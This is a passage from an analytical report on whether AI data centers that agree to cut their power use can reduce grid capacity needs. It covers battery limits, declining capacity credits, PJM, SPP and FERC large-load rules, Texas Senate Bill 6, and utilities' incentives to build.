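A 1,000 MW battery that runs for four hours holds 4,000 MWh, so one at each site would be enough for up to three data centers. With five data centers, each would need two such batteries and would have only four hours to recharge them. In those hours the grid has 1,000 MW to spare for all five sites together, so they could replace 4,000 of the 40,500 MWh they had used. If a second day like the first followed, they would start it with their batteries almost empty.

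Delaying computing work also helps least in long shortages. On the 240-point network, Chen and Zheng found almost no extra benefit from delaying work by more than three hours. This suggests that short delays are enough for daily peaks, but their model represents the year with 30 days and leaves out plant failures. In a 16-hour shortage like the longest ones in PJM, a job that waits three hours usually restarts while the grid is still short. A power cap on a training run can stay on for all 16 hours, but it cuts only part of the run's power use.

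The capacity credits in the full Nevada model decline in the same way. At 99.9% uptime, the first gigawatt of cuts replaces 670 MW of capacity and the second only 250 MW. If data centers accept more hours of cuts, at 99.5% uptime, the second gigawatt replaces 670 MW. In a simplified example from ESIG's report, a system with a 150 GW peak takes on 40 GW of new customers and needs no new capacity, but those customers give up 3% of their yearly energy. That equals 263 hours at full load, six times the largest allowance in the Nevada model.

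As the hours of cuts increase, each megawatt-hour cut is worth less. In the PJM study, cutting 200 MW for 32 hours saves the system $78 million a year, or about $12,000 per megawatt-hour. In the European study, cutting 1 terawatt-hour saves €500 million a year, or €500 per megawatt-hour. Part of the difference comes from PJM's extreme shortage of plants, which the study reflects by assuming a capacity price above the region's current cap. But the European cuts also last about four times as many hours. A saving of $12,000 per megawatt-hour would pay for almost any lost computing, while €500 is less than the rent an operator would lose by stopping its chips, so cuts at that value make sense only for work that can wait or for sites with their own power.

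The cost of providing cuts rises at the same time. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* modeled California's main grid and found that the first flexible data centers could use emergency diesel generators, which are cheap to buy and expensive to run. As more data centers connected, all of them had to cover more hours and needed equipment that costs more to buy but less to run. Where rules allowed only batteries, costs rose sharply if the batteries were used only in emergencies.

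## What utilities, grid operators and regulators will count on

A promised cut avoids the need for a power plant only if planners subtract it from the demand forecast before they decide what to build. Suppose the forecast lists the 1,000 MW data center from the earlier examples at its full demand. With a 15% reserve margin, the region arranges 1,150 MW of capacity for it. The data center may cut its demand by 250 MW on every tight day for 20 years, which makes blackouts less likely, but the plants to serve that 250 MW already exist and customers are paying for them.

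Planners can count the cut in two ways. They can list the site in the forecast at 750 MW, which lowers the capacity it needs by about 288 MW. Or they can leave the forecast at 1,000 MW and treat the cut like a power plant, discounted for the times when it wouldn't help. At the 87% credit from the Nevada study, the 250 MW cut replaces about 218 MW of capacity. Lowering the forecast saves more because planners then assume the site will stay at or below 750 MW in every tight hour, however long the shortage lasts. They have to choose one method, since using both would count the same cut twice.

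Connection studies work the same way. If the engineers model the site at 1,000 MW, they will require the extra transformer regardless of any power cuts the operator has promised to make.

PJM has one arrangement that leaves flexible demand out of its plans, but it covers only co-located load, meaning data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. In December 2025, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered PJM to offer three services for these customers, which FERC (2026) described again in June:

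- Interim non-firm service lasts until the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service.
- Firm contract demand guarantees power up to an agreed number of megawatts.
- Non-firm contract demand supplies power up to an agreed level, but only when the lines have room and there is no emergency.

PJM doesn't have to plan generating capacity for demand that a customer has promised to cut under the non-firm contract, so the customer pays no capacity charge, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

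Most data centers don't sit beside a power plant. In April 2026, the consumer group Illinois CUB (2026) wrote that there was wide agreement on leaving these data centers out of PJM's main capacity auction if they accept early power cuts. Otherwise, PJM buys capacity for demand it intends to cut, and all its customers share the cost. No active PJM stakeholder group was considering the change at the time.

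### What planners need before they subtract a cut

According to Harder, Sivaram's condition was that cuts be "verifiable and enforceable." To verify a cut, a utility needs a meter where the site connects to the grid, and readings from the chips alone are not enough. In Phoenix, a 25% cut in GPU power probably lowered the computing equipment's total by only about 17%, so a utility that had planned on 25% would have got a smaller reduction than it expected.

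The utility and the data center operator also have to agree on a baseline, the level from which they measure the cut. Suppose the 1,000 MW site usually draws 800 MW and promises to cut 250 MW. If the contract measures from 1,000 MW, the operator can comply by dropping just 50 MW. If it measures from the previous week's average, the operator can run extra jobs that week to raise the average. A limit on the site's total draw avoids both problems, because with a firm contract for 750 MW, the utility only has to check that the meter never goes above 750 MW.

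The contract also has to state how much notice the site needs, since a site that needs a day's warning can't help when a transformer fails. For PJM's three new services, FERC requires equipment that keeps the customer's power draw within its approved level. This may include a special protection scheme, which detects a particular fault and reduces the load automatically.

Planners also need to know how often they can ask for a cut and how long it can last. Tighter limits on these cuts lowered the credit in the Nevada model. A contract without limits would be worth the most to the grid, but data center operators are least likely to sign one.

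Penalties have to be larger than what the operator gains by ignoring the request. Cutting 250 MW for four hours means giving up the computing that 1,000 MWh would have powered. That computing is worth about $2.2 million at the illustrative rent worked out for the London cluster, and more than $10 million at the Brattle Group's estimate. A busy operator facing a $1 million penalty would pay it and keep computing.

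As a last resort, the utility can disconnect a site that doesn't respond. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, already requires this capability for large new customers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) summarizes SPP's terms. The customer's equipment must send load data in real time, and the transmission operator must be able to disconnect the site remotely. The customer must also follow guidelines for staying connected through brief disturbances and pay for a device that monitors grid conditions at the site.

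Disconnection is crude because the utility loses 1,000 MW of demand at once when it needed a cut of only 250 MW. SPP therefore also bars large loads from changing their draw by more than 20 MW a minute unless it directs otherwise. At that rate, a 250 MW cut takes 12.5 minutes. The London cluster cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds. A 1,000 MW site that did the same would reduce its draw at more than 20 times SPP's limit. That would help in an emergency if SPP had asked for it, but could otherwise cause trouble.

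### Early service in SPP

SPP has the most complete rules for connecting a large customer before the grid is ready for it. The rules apply to new industrial and commercial loads of at least 50 MW, or 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes a 90-day study process. Waits in some other regions are far longer, up to seven years according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. The main SPP study requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if engineers need to simulate very fast electrical disturbances. These sums are tiny for a data center that costs billions, but they may deter a developer from filing requests for a dozen sites in the hope of building one.

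In June 2026, FERC approved another SPP service for customers whose power plants or network upgrades aren't finished. SPP supplies them when it has power and room on the lines, and can cut them off when it doesn't. This lets customers start operating years earlier.

The service lasts at most seven years. SPP set the limit to push customers to secure the power plants and complete the upgrades that firm service requires, so in most cases the service will delay construction rather than avoid it. A developer can't use it to accept cuts permanently in return for never paying for the upgrade.

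### FERC's orders to six grid operators

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or change them. The six are PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators in California, New York and New England. Among other things, FERC asked for new services for flexible large loads. In the PJM order, it defined these as loads "willing and able to limit their energy withdrawals" under certain conditions. It suggested a threshold of 50 MW.

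The PJM order goes further than SPP's rules in one respect. FERC asked PJM to explain why it shouldn't offer the three co-location services to flexible data centers elsewhere on its grid, "on both an interim and permanent basis." A permanent limit on a site's draw, unlike a temporary one, could let a utility avoid building an upgrade.

FERC's finding was preliminary and rested more on arguments than on measurements. The order cites nine sets of comments from November 2025 to support its statement that flexible loads can adjust quickly and verifiably. Four came from Emerald AI, ClearPath, Verrus and AEMA, a demand-response association that relaunched ten months later. National Grid and Emerald AI were among those who told FERC that flexible customers could delay or reduce network upgrades. Microsoft, which was not on AEMA's launch list, and the organization of state regulators in MISO's region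 said the same. The regulators' support is more telling because they have no data centers to connect or software to sell.

PJM was still working on its answer when AEMA launched on 16 September. In August it had asked FERC to put the case on hold while it developed new services for flexible loads (FERC, 2026), and it scheduled one of its meetings on the proposal for the day of the launch. At an earlier meeting, PJM's director of interconnection planning outlined a process for giving large loads both firm and non-firm service (Bielak, 2026, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*).

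The major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. That could shorten the wait for every large customer, flexible or not, which would make flexibility less of an advantage.

At the end of November, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules as more fractured than ever. Even the threshold for a large load varies. The Department of Energy proposed 20 MW, FERC suggested 50 MW, and Texas uses 75 MW.

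### PJM's plan to cut data centers first

A data center chooses a flexible connection and gets something in return, but when supply runs out, grid operators order utilities to cut off some customers whether or not they agreed to it. Since 2025, PJM has tried to make new data centers among the first to be cut off in these emergencies.

Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) describes the first version of PJM's plan. It would have required large new customers to accept power cuts before others in an emergency, in exchange for paying no capacity charge. Data center developers strongly opposed it, arguing that their sites need continuous service and that the plan discriminated against them. By November 2025, PJM had withdrawn it in favor of a voluntary program, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Set to Vote on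 Official Proposal* (2025).

Two months later, PJM (2026) announced that its board had chosen a narrower version. New large customers that brought their own new generation could connect through a faster track. Those that didn't would face cuts before PJM called on the customers in its emergency demand-response programs.

PJM had few other ways to protect itself. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could refuse service to large loads it can't serve reliably, but FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 (RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026)).

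In June, PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026) presented the cuts as "an operational tool" for connecting large loads faster during a shortage of capacity. This is a much more limited view of flexibility than AEMA's, because a tool for getting through a shortage of power plants isn't a reason to build fewer of them. The PJM Independent Market Monitor (2026) said the plan had a "fundamental and fatal flaw" because nothing clearly connected the list of data centers without capacity to the rules for cutting their power.

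PJM filed the plan with FERC on 13 August as the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM said the plan would protect homes and existing customers from outages in extreme heat or cold. It would have applied to new loads of at least 50 MW from June 2027, according to Power Magazine.

As the American Public Power Association explains, PJM would have divided each cut among its zones in proportion to their new large loads that lacked matching generation, rather than ordering particular data centers to cut. Suppose one zone has 3,000 MW of such loads, another has 1,000 MW, and PJM is 800 MW short. The first zone has to cut 600 MW and the second 200 MW. States could then have used a registry of large loads to identify which customers the cuts applied to.

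Under the 2025 version of the plan, a data center's willingness to be cut first would have replaced its share of capacity. Under the August 2026 plan, PJM wanted utilities to bring new capacity at least equal to the combined peak of their new large loads, and used the cuts to cover any shortfall. A data center that agreed to cut its power use would therefore have helped PJM in an emergency without lowering PJM's target for new capacity.

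FERC had not yet ruled on PJM's large load interconnection plan when AEMA launched. On 9 October it rejected most of the plan, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It kept two small parts (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026) and left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

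The ruling complicates efforts to make cuts enforceable across a whole region. FERC oversees transmission and wholesale power, while states oversee a utility's sales to its own customers, which usually include the data centers it serves. PJM can tell a utility how much demand to shed, but the order to a data center generally has to come from the utility, under terms a state has approved, and PJM covers all or part of 13 states. Michigan regulators had already approved such terms for the Saline Township data center, whose power DTE will cut before that of its other customers.

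### Texas

FERC's June orders didn't cover ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, because that grid is largely separate from neighboring grids and mostly outside FERC's authority. Texas has its own law, Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025 and applies to new loads of at least 75 MW.

The law provides for both kinds of cut. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders blackouts, and they get no payment for this. It also directs the state to create a voluntary service in which large customers compete to be paid for cutting their power use ahead of an expected emergency, with a day's notice.

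A customer can also register as a controllable load, which is a separate and older option. ERCOT then sends the customer instructions every few minutes, much as it does for a power plant, and the customer can earn money by providing reserves. This suits a load that can follow a signal up and down all day. The field trials tested something closer to the voluntary emergency service, in which a cluster drops to a set level and stays there for several hours.

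The main programs compare as follows.

| Program | Who it covers | What they must cut | What they gain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP's conditional service | New loads of 50 MW or more (10 MW on lower-voltage lines) | Any demand without firm service, when power or lines are short | Service before plants and upgrades are ready, for up to seven years | Approved in June 2026 |
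| PJM's services for co-located load | Data centers that share a connection with a power plant | Demand above the contracted level, and non-firm demand in an emergency | Earlier service, or no capacity charge for non-firm demand | FERC set some terms in June 2026 and ordered further filings |
| New services under FERC's June orders | Flexible loads, probably of 50 MW or more | Depends on each operator's proposal | Possibly the same benefits as co-located load in PJM | Operators filed proposals on 16 November |
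| PJM's interim service | New loads of 50 MW or more without new capacity | Demand not matched by capacity, before other customers cut | A connection without bringing new generation | FERC rejected most of it on 9 October |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New loads of 75 MW or more | Demand during ordered blackouts; more if they sell voluntary cuts | Payment for the voluntary cuts only | In force since June 2025 |

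### Do utilities want to build less?

Utilities have good reason to be careful about relying on data centers to cut their power use. AES, an AEMA member, told FERC that its Ohio utility expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. If the utility relied on cuts equal to a quarter of that new load and they didn't happen, it would be about 1.6 GW short, roughly half its current peak. Its customers would lose power, and the data centers' software suppliers would not have to answer to the state regulator for the outage.

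Pomerantz, writing a week before AEMA's launch, expects investor-owned utilities to fight the reforms he wants at least as hard as developers do, because the reforms threaten the utilities' profits.

The way regulators set those profits supports his argument. A utility earns a return on what it builds but generally passes on fuel costs without a markup. When sales rise, regulators eventually lower rates to match, so the utility can't keep the extra revenue for long, but it earns a return on a new substation for decades.

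Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that roughly 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. If shareholders supplied half of that and regulators allowed them a 10% return (both illustrative figures), they would earn $600 million in the first year. If flexible data centers had made a tenth of the investment unnecessary, shareholders would earn $60 million less that year. They would lose far less if the investment were delayed by three years than if it were never made, so a utility that cares mainly about profit should strongly prefer temporary flexible connections to permanent ones.

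Others besides Pomerantz have raised the issue. In September, Martucci (2026) reported in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that people working to weed out speculative projects named the utility profit model as one complication. A utility that earns more when it builds more has little reason to question an inflated forecast.

According to Pomerantz, utilities usually answer that data centers will pay their fair share. He finds this hard to check. Alabama Power, for instance, redacted every key term in the data center contracts it filed. This also leaves part of his argument unanswered, because a utility earns its return on a new substation whether the data center or other customers pay for it, unless the data center pays the construction cost up front.

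Utilities don't yet seem to have terms they can rely on, which fits the lack of common guidelines that Trabish reported in June. Some investor-owned utilities have also argued for reforms that could reduce construction, as National Grid did in its comments to FERC. DTE told FERC that studying new plants and large loads together could reveal cheaper transmission solutions.

A utility that distrusts a data center's promise and one that wants to build a substation will both plan for the full 1,000 MW, so outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. But if the data center's operator offered automatic controls, a hard limit of 750 MW and a penalty larger than the revenue it would lose by cutting power, and the utility still insisted on building for 1,000 MW, reliability would be a weak justification.

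Publicly owned utilities offer another comparison, since they have no shareholders. The city of Santa Clara, for example, owns Silicon Valley Power, which is Nvidia and Emerald AI's partner in the pilot there. If such utilities grant flexible connections much more readily than investor-owned ones with similar networks, that would support Pomerantz's argument. The comparison would have to account for each network's spare capacity, because a city utility with none may offer flexible terms only because it cannot offer any others.

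### Earlier connections and avoided upgrades

The most direct evidence would be a data center that started early, or an upgrade a utility dropped, because of an agreement to cut power use. FERC cites no example of either in the PJM order's passage on flexible loads. It relies on comments and its own earlier findings about what flexibility could "potentially" do.

In late 2025, Aligned Data Centers and Calibrant, which later joined AEMA, announced plans for a 31 MW battery beside an Aligned campus in the Pacific Northwest. They said it would let the campus expand years before the utility could have finished ordinary upgrades. If the project works as planned, it will be a real example of flexibility leading to earlier service, but the flexibility will come from a battery, so the chips won't need to slow down. Earlier service also doesn't mean that the utility will never build the upgrades.

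The Google contract in Indiana is the best-documented case on the generation side, but the utility never calculated what the cuts in power use alone would save.

The biggest recent drop in planned capacity appears to have come instead from utilities lowering their forecasts of large loads. In July 2026, PJM proposed a one-time purchase to cover a shortfall of about 6,800 MW left by its capacity auction for 2028/29. FERC halted the plan around the end of September. By early November, the revised purchase could be as small as 630 MW because of the lower forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

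The planned purchase shrank by about 6,200 MW. By comparison, PJM's forecast, cited in FERC's June order, is that data centers will add 30 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030. A 25% cut by all of them would free 7,500 MW. The drop in the planned purchase shows how much capacity depends on the demand a utility forecasts for each data center. It isn't evidence that utilities had begun to count flexibility, because forecasts can also fall when developers cancel or delay projects, or turn out to have asked several utilities to serve the same one. Madaeni (2026) argues in *Data centers don’t need special treatment to get power faster* that projects should earn a clearer path to service by making their demand more predictable and financially secure as well as controllable. He runs a company that sells battery software to data centers, but the PJM figures support him on predictability.

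A utility could document an avoided upgrade by publishing two connection studies for the same site, one at full demand and one with the agreed cuts. The difference between their equipment lists would be the projected saving. Confirming it would require checking, perhaps ten years later, that the utility had still not built the extra equipment.
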